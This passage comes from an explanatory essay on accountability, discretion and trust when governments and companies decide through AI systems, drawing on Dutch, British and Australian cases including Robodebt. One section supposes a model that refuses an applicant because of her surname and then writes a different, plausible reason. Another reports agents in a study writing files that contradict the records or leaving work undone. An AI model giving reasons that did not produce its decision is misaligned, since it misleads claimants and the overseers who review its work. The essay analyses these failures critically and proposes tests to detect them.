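# Accountability and trust when institutions speak through AI

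## Accountability, discretion and trust: the basic ideas

Public agencies and companies increasingly place AI systems between themselves and the people they deal with. These systems, called AI intermediaries, may advise officials, answer customers' questions or settle claims, and some institutions have given them official titles. Researchers in law, political science and public administration study how this practice affects accountability, meaning whether a person can still get a wrong decision changed and whether anyone has to answer for it. Related studies measure how it affects people's trust in the institution.

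### One letter, decided twice

A claimant in Britain who receives Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, might learn by letter that her payment will fall because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) thinks she earned more last month than she reported. Claimants should get such a decision in writing, with reasons and whom to contact, according to Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations*.

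Suppose first that a caseworker made the decision. The caseworker compared the claimant's payslips with the department's records, concluded that one was missing, and wrote the reasons into the letter. The government's guidance, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, sets out what the claimant can do next. She can ring the benefits office for an explanation or ask for a written statement of reasons. She usually has one month to request a reconsideration, in which someone looks at her whole claim again and her payment may stay the same, rise, fall or stop. If she still disagrees, she can appeal to a tribunal independent of government, where a judge hears both sides. The caseworker who gave the reasons could have decided otherwise, and other people can still change the decision. The caseworker answers to a manager for an error, the department to the tribunal, and the minister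 to Parliament.

Now suppose that an AI system made the decision. The letter can look the same, and its reasons may even read better. But no official weighed the payslips, so whoever picks up the phone has to explain a decision that no colleague made. The claimant can still ask for reconsideration and appeal, though the first person to think about her case is now the person reviewing it. In Britain, section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows a benefit decision to be made by an officer or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Services Australia's *Social Security Guide* lists a comparable provision, under which the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. In the British case, then, an officer is responsible for an error, at least on paper, but that responsibility is for running the machine, and the officer need never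 have seen this claimant's payslips.

### Which steps of accountability an AI system can perform

Much of the research on algorithms and accountability uses a definition from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship with two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge what it did. That judgment may have consequences for the actor. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The claimant on the phone is a weak forum by this standard, since she can question and judge but has to go to the tribunal for her judgment to have consequences.

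Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them an institution merely hands out information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can obtain redress even though they cannot punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise counts remedies among the outcomes, since people expect an institution to put a failed service right. Openness alone does not meet the definition. The DWP could publish every line of its software and still be unaccountable for the letter if no particular body examined it.

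An AI system can produce an explanation on request. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) propose treating the system as a "proxy actor", whose stated reasons serve auditors as an account of its conduct, while denying that it is a real actor. They acknowledge a dispute over whether such reasons reflect what produced the output, but reply that a forum judges the explanation it receives and cannot observe anyone's inner workings. That is reasonable for their intended use, in which an auditor looks for patterns across many outputs, but it helps the claimant much less. If the letter gives a missing payslip as the reason for the cut, but the cause was a duplicated record, she will spend her month looking for a payslip instead of getting the record corrected.

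The system fails at the last step. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system, and that it has no concept of punishment. They compare answerability with a company directorship. An institution has to appoint a director, however expert the candidate, and it appoints those it expects to justify their conduct and bear the results.

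Under present arrangements, any consequences imposed for an AI system's errors must fall on a person or organisation behind it. Engineers can prevent the next error by retraining a faulty system or switching it off, much as a reprimand might, but someone has to decide to do that, and the forum needs power over that person. Company liability is a stronger argument for holding the system itself accountable, because it shows that law can make an artificial entity answerable. However, a company has assets to lose and directors who mind losing them, and an AI system has neither unless people supply them.

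Finding the person responsible was hard before AI. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member alike, or each individual in proportion to his or her part. An AI intermediary adds developers and vendors to the people involved. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators want responsibility to lie with the company that deploys an AI agent, rather than with the vendor of the model. It also reports that practitioners in companies find it hard to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions.

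### Four roles of an AI intermediary

The extent of this trouble depends on the job the institution gives the system. A system that advises staff leaves the formal chain of responsibility unchanged. In November 2026 the DWP was testing a model that picks out benefit claims for review, IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions, but the model replaces the official's own first look at the files. In other settings, the system replaces staff's own reading of a document. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary came out "completely different" from the original. She noticed because she read it, and the participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong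 care plan.

When an AI system speaks to the public, it replaces the official at the counter, whose word people rely on. It can do harm even if it makes no decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An employer who followed the city's advice would have broken the law.

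A decider replaces the caseworker's judgment, as in the second version of the letter. In practice, the line between deciding and assisting is blurred. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes the DWP's automation as replacing rule-based processing steps while leaving decisions to the Secretary of State. It also finds that the automation leads to significant errors in many cases. If software sets the figure for a claimant's earnings and the payment follows from that figure, the official who signs the result has decided little.

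The nominal office-holder is an AI system with a title such as minister or board member. The United Arab Emirates' plan for agentic government makes this a practical possibility. The system takes the place of the person whom a parliament or a court would otherwise summon. The title alone is little evidence of who exercises power, since staff may write everything the system puts out. Nguyen and colleagues use "nominal responsibility" for the opposite mismatch, in which a person answers for a system on paper but lacks the authority to intervene in it. The officer responsible for the DWP's computer could end up in that position.

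### Discretion, contestability and human review

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among lawful courses of action in a particular case. For example, a claimant who misses the one-month limit for challenging a decision may still ask for reconsideration if she has a good reason, such as a stay in hospital or a bereavement. An official has to decide whether nursing a sick parent counts as a good reason. Public workers who deal directly with citizens and have this discretion over their cases are called street-level bureaucrats.

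Software can apply a standard uniformly, which protects claimants from an official's whims, but it copes poorly with circumstances its designers did not foresee. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* warns that automating welfare decisions without human oversight may also be unlawful, either as a delegation of authority or as a "fettering" of discretion, in which a public body restricts its own judgment in cases it ought to consider individually.

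Contestability is how far an affected person can, in practice, challenge a decision and get it changed. The claimant has a right to challenge, but she also needs reasons specific enough to rebut and evidence that bears on them. She cannot reclaim the cost of that evidence, and a review may lower her payment further. Contestability and accountability can each exist without the other. A tribunal may restore her money without anyone explaining how the error arose, and a parliamentary committee may censure a minister without any claimant being better off.

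Human review is a check by a person of a machine's decision, either before it takes effect or on appeal. The social worker's reading of the Copilot summary was a check beforehand, while reconsideration of a benefit comes afterwards. Neither is worth much if the reviewer simply agrees with the machine. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, warn that oversight can be ineffective because of a lack of resources or automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason not to.

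### Trust, trustworthiness and perceived control

Trust is something that people give or withhold. Trustworthiness is a matter of how honest, competent and reliable the person or institution they are judging is. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that trust is valuable to those who give it only when they place it well, and that polls of trust are no evidence of trustworthiness. In a 2007 British poll that she cites, 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures measure public attitudes towards the two professions and cannot be used to establish whether doctors are honest, either individually or in general.

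In O'Neill's view, a good system of accountability gives institutions an incentive to behave well and gives outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system may do the first but not the second. She observes that polls generally showed falling trust over the same decades in which institutions were audited more and more. This correlation has several possible causes, including real misconduct, but it counts against the assumption that more accountability automatically brings more trust. A fall in trust after an agency adopts AI is also not bad in itself, because people ought to trust the system less if it makes poor decisions.

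Surveys also differ in whether they ask about a particular decision, the institution that made it, or perceived control, which is people's sense that they can still influence the public decisions that affect them. The claimant may accept that her own reduction was correct and still distrust the DWP, or think the decision was wrong but trust the department to fix it.

Wuttke and colleagues measured trust in government by asking whether people agreed with two statements, that the government always acts in citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. They measured perceived loss of control by asking whether the country is losing control over important government decisions, and whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that shape the respondent's life. When British participants read about AI bringing benefits to routine government work, their trust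 rose and their sense of control fell. The rise in trust calls for some caution, because a text that presents AI as efficient encourages readers to agree that government decides quickly. Both pairs of questions concern government in general, so neither measures whether people would accept a particular decision about themselves.

### Fixed rules, machine learning and agents

In fixed-rule software, such as Florida's platform for assessing eligibility for benefits, people write the rules and the computer applies them. An error usually lies in a rule that someone coded wrongly or in the input data. In machine learning, the system derives its rules from past data. Experts can sometimes inspect these rules. For example, auditors can read the weights in the statistical formula used to score families' risk of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. With large neural networks, including the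 language models behind current chatbots, experts mostly have to test the system's behaviour from outside.

An agentic system, usually a language model connected to other software, carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human input between them. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, in this direction, so that it can query public databases on its own. Oversight has to change because, while an official can read a drafted letter before it goes out, an agent may have searched records, filled in forms and contacted another office before anyone looks.

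Much of the historical evidence concerns fixed rules and machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, probably the best-known failure, used fixed rules. Rystrøm and colleagues, who supplied the examples from Florida, Allegheny and Estonia, coded 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found none that studied an agentic system. This is partly because recent papers have had less time to gather citations. The papers also had defects that are harder to excuse: 55% gave too little detail to identify the type of system studied, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than that system could support.

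### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Theories of discretion and responsibility describe how blame and power could shift when an institution automates, but not how often they do. Official inquiries can reconstruct a single failure in detail from documents and testimony, but governments tend to order them only after something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary performance.

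Comparisons of several disputes have a similar bias. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) selected 43 of 87 candidate cases, looking for well-documented, high-impact ones in which identifiable people made concrete demands. These cases can show how institutions respond to a challenge, but not what share of challenges succeed, and they leave out people who gave up quietly. Court rulings decide who is liable on particular facts under one country's law, and they cover only litigants who could afford to continue.

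Appeal statistics cover far more people, but only those who appealed. A high overturn rate may reflect poor decisions, a well-advised group of appellants, or new evidence that the first decision-maker did not have. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because researchers can vary one feature of a scenario and hold the rest constant, but the scenarios are artificial. Participants in the study by Wuttke and colleagues read short hypothetical descriptions in a survey that took a median of six and a half minutes, and they had no benefit of their own at stake. The record of AI agents now in use concerns real institutions, but it is short, and much of it comes from the governments and companies promoting the agents.

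## Theories of where discretion and responsibility go

### Why front-line workers make policy

When a parliament votes to help poor families with their rent, a clerk still has to decide whether each family has proved that it is poor. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that officials who make such decisions, including police officers, teachers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, make public policy as well as carrying it out. They have wide discretion over individual cases and considerable independence from their managers, and their separate decisions add up to what the agency does, whatever its official policy. For example, prison guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", and each guard had to judge which looks were insolent.

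More detailed rules do not necessarily reduce this freedom. In Lipsky's account, American welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Shortage of time has a similar effect. A caseworker with too many clients cannot treat each of them as an individual, so she sorts them into types and develops shortcuts. Managers may tolerate shortcuts that break agency policy because the office could not finish its work without them. In Boston, judges sent more defendants to counselling and job-training schemes than the schemes could take, sometimes ignoring the eligibility rules, because a referral let the judges avoid choosing between prison and release without penalty. The schemes' administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on the same judges for clients.

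Lipsky expected discretion to survive because many public jobs are too complicated to write down as instructions, and because people want officials to respond to unusual circumstances. He also thought discretion helped legitimize the welfare state by encouraging clients to believe that the worker in front of them could help. He wrote that society was not prepared to abandon such decisions to "machines and programmed formats". He made an exception for some routine work, such as handling gun permits, in which staff met the public but decided little. Dutch student grants do not fit that exception, because officials once had wide discretion over them, yet computers had largely taken over the work by 1986.

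### From the counter to the software

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, used the history of Dutch student grants to argue that computers had moved discretion elsewhere. Officials originally decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. The computers that arrived in the mid-1960s only stored records and printed decisions. But printing standard decisions required staff to sort cases into standard categories, using standard questions and data. Each step the department automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s, an official could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed.

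A new law in 1986 set out in detail how to assess student grant applications, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had awarded grants. A person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency at this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency connected its computers to those of the tax authority and the municipalities. Hardly anyone in the resulting system-level bureaucracy handles individual cases, except at the help desk or after an objection.

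Discretion now belongs largely to the system designers and the lawyers who work with them. They decide what a vague word in a statute means and which databases to connect, and each choice applies to every applicant. For example, designers built a particular reading of the rules on travel expenses into the student-finance software, and an administrative court later rejected it. The designers had in effect made policy, although a court could overrule them once someone brought a case.

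Lawmakers also played a part in the change. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. A new system then moved speeding from criminal to administrative law. Cameras recorded the offence, and each excess speed carried a fixed fine. Prosecutors could no longer reduce the fine when a sign had been missing. The law had to change into a form that a computer could apply, so software alone did not remove that power. Bovens and Zouridis add that nobody explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable.

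Their argument covers only large agencies that apply detailed if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. They leave open whether teaching, nursing and policing will change in the same way. Their two examples are both Dutch agencies that had already changed, so the examples cannot establish how common the change is.

In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) revised the theory after two more Dutch case studies. Computers made 77% of child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. They add that such agencies now form chains. A municipality registers a birth, its database passes the details to the child-benefit agency, and that agency's decision prompts another computer to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. Mistakes can pass down the same chain. Some systems could not withdraw a decision retroactively,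 so the only remedy was a note on the record saying that it was inaccurate.

More people also had discretion than the 2002 theory had suggested. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers worked in a separate building and proposed changes to the software. Management had to approve the changes, but in practice the developers steered much of the work. Data analysts choose which patterns will mark a tax return as a possible fraud. The officials who still decide cases mostly see those the software sets aside for them, so its designers affect even the discretion that remains at the front line.

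### An exception that a programmer must foresee

Dutch grant officials used to decide whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay, and if so, they could disregard the parents' expected contribution. Suppose the full grant is €400 a month and the rules expect a father on a certain income to contribute €250, leaving the student €150. This student's father has thrown her out and gives her nothing. A caseworker with discretion reads her letter, rings her college and sets the father's contribution at zero, so the student gets €400. The caseworker needed the authority to make an exception and the time for a phone call, but not a definition of estrangement in advance.

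A programmer has to write the exception before the student applies. He might set the contribution at zero if the student declares that she has no contact with her father and has lived at another address for 12 months. A student who left home 11 months ago then gets €150. Another student, whose father rings once a month to shout at her, cannot truthfully declare that they have no contact, so she also gets €150. A third lives apart from a father who quietly pays her rent, and she gets €400 if she lies on the form. The programmer can add conditions, but only for situations that somebody has already thought of. If he writes no exception, the software automatically receives the father's income from the tax authority and subtracts €250, although nobody has considered whether this student should live on €150.

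Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which let citizens point out circumstances that the software does not cover. In this example, a box on the form might send the application to a caseworker. That restores some discretion, but only if the student notices the box and the caseworker has legal power to depart from the formula. The chains described in 2020 create a further difficulty, because another agency may already have used the wrong figure by the time the caseworker corrects the grant.

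### Curtailment, enablement and the case against discretion

Researchers disagree about how far this account applies to the staff who remain. Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, distinguished a "curtailment thesis", that technology reduces or abolishes front-line discretion, from an "enablement thesis", that it gives workers and citizens more resources for action. A caseworker with a good database can learn in a minute what once took a week of letters, and a student who can see the income figure on her pre-filled form can point out an error in it.

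Some evidence suggests that staff keep their discretion. Paraciani and Rizza (2025) found that digital tools gave front-line workers more information for assessing people's situations, but that the workers used the tools only partly and preferred their traditional relationship with clients. Zouridis and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that computers had hidden discretion at the operational level, not moved it. Staff who cannot override a decision can sometimes change what they enter. An official who cannot set the father's €250 to zero might record that the student has no known father, so that she gets her €400. This hidden discretion is worse for accountability than the open discretion it replaces, because nobody reviewing the file could tell that an official had made an exception or ask whether it was justified.

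Busch and Henriksen (2018), in *Digital Discretion*, reviewed the literature and suggested that using computers in officials' decisions can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. They also concluded that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking. The theses that computers curtail discretion and that they help officials use it are compatible, because officials can lose authority to decide while gaining better means of deciding well. A caseworker may have an excellent file on a student but no power to depart from the formula that decides the case. The evidence that computers curtail discretion is strong for tax and benefit agencies where they settle most cases, but much weaker for social work, where officials still have to meet clients.

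Whether curtailing discretion is a loss depends on how officials used it. Dutch grant officials gave women students less than men because a woman could supposedly sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Two students in the same position could receive different grants and might never find out. Lipsky sympathised with front-line workers but thought that at their worst they gave in to favouritism and stereotyping.

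Bovens and Zouridis observe that software does not look out of the window. They cite research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. That finding counts against the common assumption that a mixture of human and machine is the safest arrangement. But a program can contain a prejudice as easily as an official can, and it will apply the prejudice to everyone. An auditor could at least find a prejudiced rule in the code, provided that somebody could read the code.

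Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, defend the variety of officials' judgments on different grounds. Following the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, they argue that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another, and that some of them will question a bad instruction or blow the whistle. A government that replaced them with AI systems similar to each other would lose that protection. This is a good reason to keep a range of people in an institution, but a less persuasive reason to let a student's grant depend on which official opens her file. An agency could keep this benefit and treat applicants more fairly by allowing officials to make exceptions and requiring them to record why, so that a reviewer can compare cases.

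### Whether responsibility disappears

The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, becomes harder in a chain of computers. Suppose the €250 in the student's case is wrong. The tax authority may have supplied an old figure, a lawyer may have defined income badly, a programmer may have misunderstood the lawyer, or a manager may have released the software without a proper test. All four may also have done passable work, and the error may have arisen from the way their work combined.

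Someone can still be held legally responsible. Zouridis and colleagues note that engineers and analysts work under the formal powers of ministers and senior managers, who have to approve each new application or link. But the student may not get an explanation. In both agencies they studied, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because the software had been added to over many years. A minister could apologise to the student and repay her without being able to say what had gone wrong. These systems used fixed rules, so machine learning did not cause the obscurity, and better records would have prevented at least some of it.

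Machine learning raises a more fundamental doubt. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, fully predict what it will do, so they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. Nobody else can fairly be blamed either, and he called this a responsibility gap. The argument is plausible for blame over a particular output. If a model refuses one student because of a pattern that no engineer could have anticipated, it seems unfair to blame the engineer. But the agency knew when it acquired the system that some errors would be unpredictable. It can answer for its decision to use the system on grants and for its choice of checks. Its obligation to repay the student need not depend on anyone being to blame.

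Schmitz and Bryson similarly use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people mistakenly treat an AI system as a moral agent. They argue that such arrangements result from decisions about technology and organisation, and that an institution can decide differently. It can require that every line of responsibility end with a person and that staff be able to verify that the systems they work with function correctly. Schmitz and Bryson distinguish this verification from understanding a system's internal mechanism. A person can check whether a model has marked the right points of dispute in two documents without knowing how the model found them.

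They also say that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy, on the loose assumption that people can still read both the legislation and the outputs. That seems too optimistic for predictions. An official can check a marked document against the original in a few minutes, but she has nothing to check a family's child abuse risk score against, because the harm has not happened and may never happen. The agency can measure the model's accuracy over thousands of families, and should answer for the result, but the official cannot tell from that measurement whether this family's score is right.

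The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a different failure, in which a worker takes the blame for an automated system that he or she could hardly control. The worker protects the system and the institution behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by collapsing in a crash. The Dutch grant official of the early 1980s could easily have taken the blame in this way, because she was formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

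Responsibility in her case has fallen on the wrong person rather than disappeared, possibly to the institution's advantage, because disciplining an official looks like accountability. Adding another human reviewer would not help unless that reviewer had the information and authority to stop a bad decision. None of these arguments relieves the agency of responsibility, although it may have trouble explaining an error or may try to shift the blame. Matthias is right, though, that there may be no individual who deserves blame for a particular outcome.

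### Delegation and the loss of control

Principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to study delegation, treats the same trouble as a problem of control. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as a contractor, who knows more about the work and may have different aims. Wuttke and colleagues, who based their British survey experiment on this theory, regard an AI system as the agent and identify three difficulties. Assessability concerns whether the principal can tell how the agent reaches its decisions, and dependency concerns whether the principal can take the task back. Contestability, in their usage, includes both the government's power to correct the system and the citizen's chance to challenge it.

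A grant agency that had handed its assessments to a purchased model would face all of these problems. It could count the refusals but might be unable to explain why the model had refused a particular student. After a few years, the caseworkers who knew how to judge a family's circumstances would have left, so the agency could not switch the model off without stopping the grants. Staff who had never assessed an application would then handle the appeals, and would find it hard to say what the model should have done.

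Wuttke and colleagues describe a process they call "failure by success", in which good early results persuade a government to delegate more work and cut the staff who could check or replace the system. The difficulties become obvious only when reversing the decision is expensive. This is a forecast from theory, and it seems most likely to come true where an agency counts staff savings as the main benefit, because it would need those staff to reverse the decision.

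The standard theory assumes a self-interested agent that may shirk, and its remedy is to reward good work and penalise bad. An AI system does not shirk, so Wuttke and colleagues replace laziness with biased data and badly specified objectives. That works well enough as a diagnosis, but an agency cannot motivate a model with rewards or penalties. It can test the model, restrict it or replace it. Incentives still work on the vendor, which has money to lose. The standard theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms of the contract, but Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that governments often have to accept a vendor's standard product. The agency may then have little control over either the model or the vendor.

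### Discretion over many steps

The AI agents now coming into use complicate both theories. (Here "agent" means an agentic AI system, whereas in principal-agent theory it means anyone or anything that acts for a principal.) An agent chooses which records to open, whom to contact and when to stop, and any of these choices may determine the result. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this spreads discretion over a course of action, so oversight has to happen while the system is running. Findings about single decisions may not apply to agents. For example, an explanation that makes people regard one decision as more accountable may not do the same for a process of 100 steps.

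Unlike the fixed rules, an agent in the grant example could read the student's letter, ask her college for confirmation and propose the full €400. This would partly reverse the change that Bovens and Zouridis described, because judgment about the individual would return to the handling of her case, although a person would not be making that judgment. If the agent refused without opening the college's reply, the refusal might contain no visible mistake, and a reviewer would have to work out what the agent had not read.

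In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what AI agents do with discretion. They built four simulated workplaces, such as a city allocating a participatory budget and a hospital planning ward staffing. Each contained realistic files with problems to find and known solutions. They ran ten language models 2,400 times under instructions that ranged from "Do what you want" to an explicit request for a summary. Under the open instructions, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half.

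A further 600 runs used an instruction closer to what a busy manager might say: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Most models behaved much as before. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used its discretion most. It worked on one of the hidden problems in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records, so its work also most needed checking.

These rates are a poor guide to the agents that institutions can buy today. Nearly all the models were small or more than a year old, and performance differed greatly between them. The simulation also gave agents no way to ask a colleague a question, although in 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent stated that it needed an instruction. The experiment is more useful for identifying kinds of failure. An agent that does nothing, or asks what to do, returns the discretion to the worker who tried to delegate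 it. A report with a wrong budget figure creates new work, because someone has to check it against the files. A reviewer who looks only at finished documents would catch the wrong figure but miss the work the agent left undone. This supports Rystrøm and colleagues' argument that checking single outputs is not enough.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important discretion is exercised when the system is designed. He describes an "oversight fallacy", in which a person reviews results after someone has already fixed the objectives and trade-offs that produced them. He imagines a city platform that balances costs, environmental targets and performance. It gradually directs investment to prosperous neighbourhoods, though no single decision is clearly wrong. Residents complain to their councillors, who never voted on how much weight to give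 equality.

Santoro largely applies Bovens and Zouridis's argument to newer technology, and the argument is as strong there. Elected politicians should approve a system's objectives before it goes into use. But Santoro also cites the Allegheny child-welfare score as an example of authority passing to a system. That score comes from an inspectable formula and supports human screening, so it is weak evidence about systems that set their own intermediate goals. To explain a particular result from an AI agent, a public agency would need a record of both the agent's design and the choices made during that run.

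### The "fourth settlement"

Most of these theories treat AI as a threat to accountability. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that it could also be a remedy. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that has affected American government since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Complicated problems require expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what the experts do. Administrative law responded in three settlements by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Each requirement made individual decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to follow. A recent revision of one air-quality standard changed a single number, but took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction.

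Caputo calls the missing quality scrutability, meaning how easily outsiders can understand government action. He divides it into knowing the reasons for a decision and knowing who is responsible for it. One can improve without the other. In June 2026, for example, the Supreme Court strengthened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. This made it clearer who was responsible for those agencies, but it did not help anyone understand how an air-quality standard works.

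He thinks AI might help people understand the reasons by translating technical material into plain language and identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion. A court or a citizens' group could use it to query a record of thousands of pages at little cost. In return, agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system, and follow a new legal procedure for any update that in effect changed the rule. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, rather than deferring to agencies' expertise as they once did.

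The dossier addresses a problem documented in the Dutch case studies, because an agency that records each version of its software is more likely to find out which rule it applied to a particular person. The rest of the argument is more speculative. A court that uses one AI system to understand another's work has to know whether the summary left out an important assumption, so the assessability problem remains. Deferring to audits also carries a risk for individuals. A model could pass every test of average accuracy and still be wrong about the student with the estranged father, because the test data include few people like her. Caputo mainly addresses oversight of federal agencies by courts and Congress, and his proposals would help those overseers more than a claimant, unless she also kept the right to have someone look at her own case.

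### Whether an AI system's reasons produced its decision

Critics' complaint that AI could not explain itself was fair for many older systems, because a neural network might produce only a risk score. Current language models readily write relevant and fluent reasons, but those reasons may not have influenced the decision. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that persuasive language can give an unfaithful explanation more authority than it deserves.

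How much the process inside the model matters depends on the decision. If a rule allows only one result and the letter correctly applies the rule to the correct facts, the student has what she needs. She can check the income figure and the arithmetic, and the model's process makes no difference to her entitlement. Written reasons of this kind can be checked without knowing how the model produced them, which is why Schmitz and Bryson think an institution can do without a full account of the mechanism. But when the decision involves discretion, several results may be lawful, and each may have a respectable reason. A model could refuse the student because of her surname or postcode and then write that her evidence was insufficient. Even if her evidence was thin, she would have a grievance if the model had accepted equally thin evidence from other students.

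Officials also give reasons that did not drive their decisions, sometimes without knowing it, and nobody can inspect their brains. Schmitz and Bryson make this comparison, but they also cite an argument by Sparrow and Flenady that giving reasons is a moral act. An official who tells the student that her evidence was too thin is answerable for that statement. A superior can question the official about it, and she may suffer if it was false. Nobody is answerable in this way for a model's statement until a person or an institution adopts it. But if an official has to sign the letter without having examined the file, her signature creates a moral crumple zone, and the student does not learn the real cause of the decision.

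Tests can provide some of the missing information. Schmitz and Bryson cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, for whom a legitimate explanation should hold up when the inputs change slightly and should identify what caused the result. An examiner could run the student's case again with a letter from her college added. If the model still refused, the lack of evidence probably did not cause the refusal. The examiner could then restore the original file and change only the surname. If many runs then produced approvals instead of refusals, the surname had an influence that the refusal letter did not mention. Many runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

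The student cannot carry out such a test, since she has no access to the system and only one refusal, with nothing to compare it to. The agency, an auditor or a tribunal would have to do it for her. They would need the version of the model that handled her application, its instructions and the records it opened. If the vendor has replaced that version and the agency kept no copy, they can test only the newer version.

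## Robodebt: inquiries into an automated debt scheme

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments the government thought people should not have received. Computers compared benefit records with tax records, estimated what each person had earned, and sent demands for money to many people who owed nothing. After a change of government in May 2022, ministers set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, in which Commissioner Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

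### From a tax record to a debt

People on income support in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Someone who loses work in March therefore gets help that month. Employers, however, may give the tax office a single total for the financial year, which does not show when the employee earned the money.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years, but only to choose cases for investigation. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the figures still did not match, required the employer to supply more exact figures. The officer could raise a debt only after completing these steps.

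As the Royal Commission describes it, Robodebt allowed Human Services to establish a debt from the tax figure without any of this work. When the software found a discrepancy, Human Services wrote to the recipient and told her to explain it online. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Wherever the average exceeded what she could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. Human Services then recovered the money by deducting it from her current benefit, collecting instalments, using debt collectors or taking it from her tax refund. It could also add a 10% penalty.

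The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from the three financial years to June 2013, and the government later added five more years. Ministers expected the budget package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly from these debts. After September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week, whereas its staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year.

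Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully reporting no earnings. Suppose also that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight.

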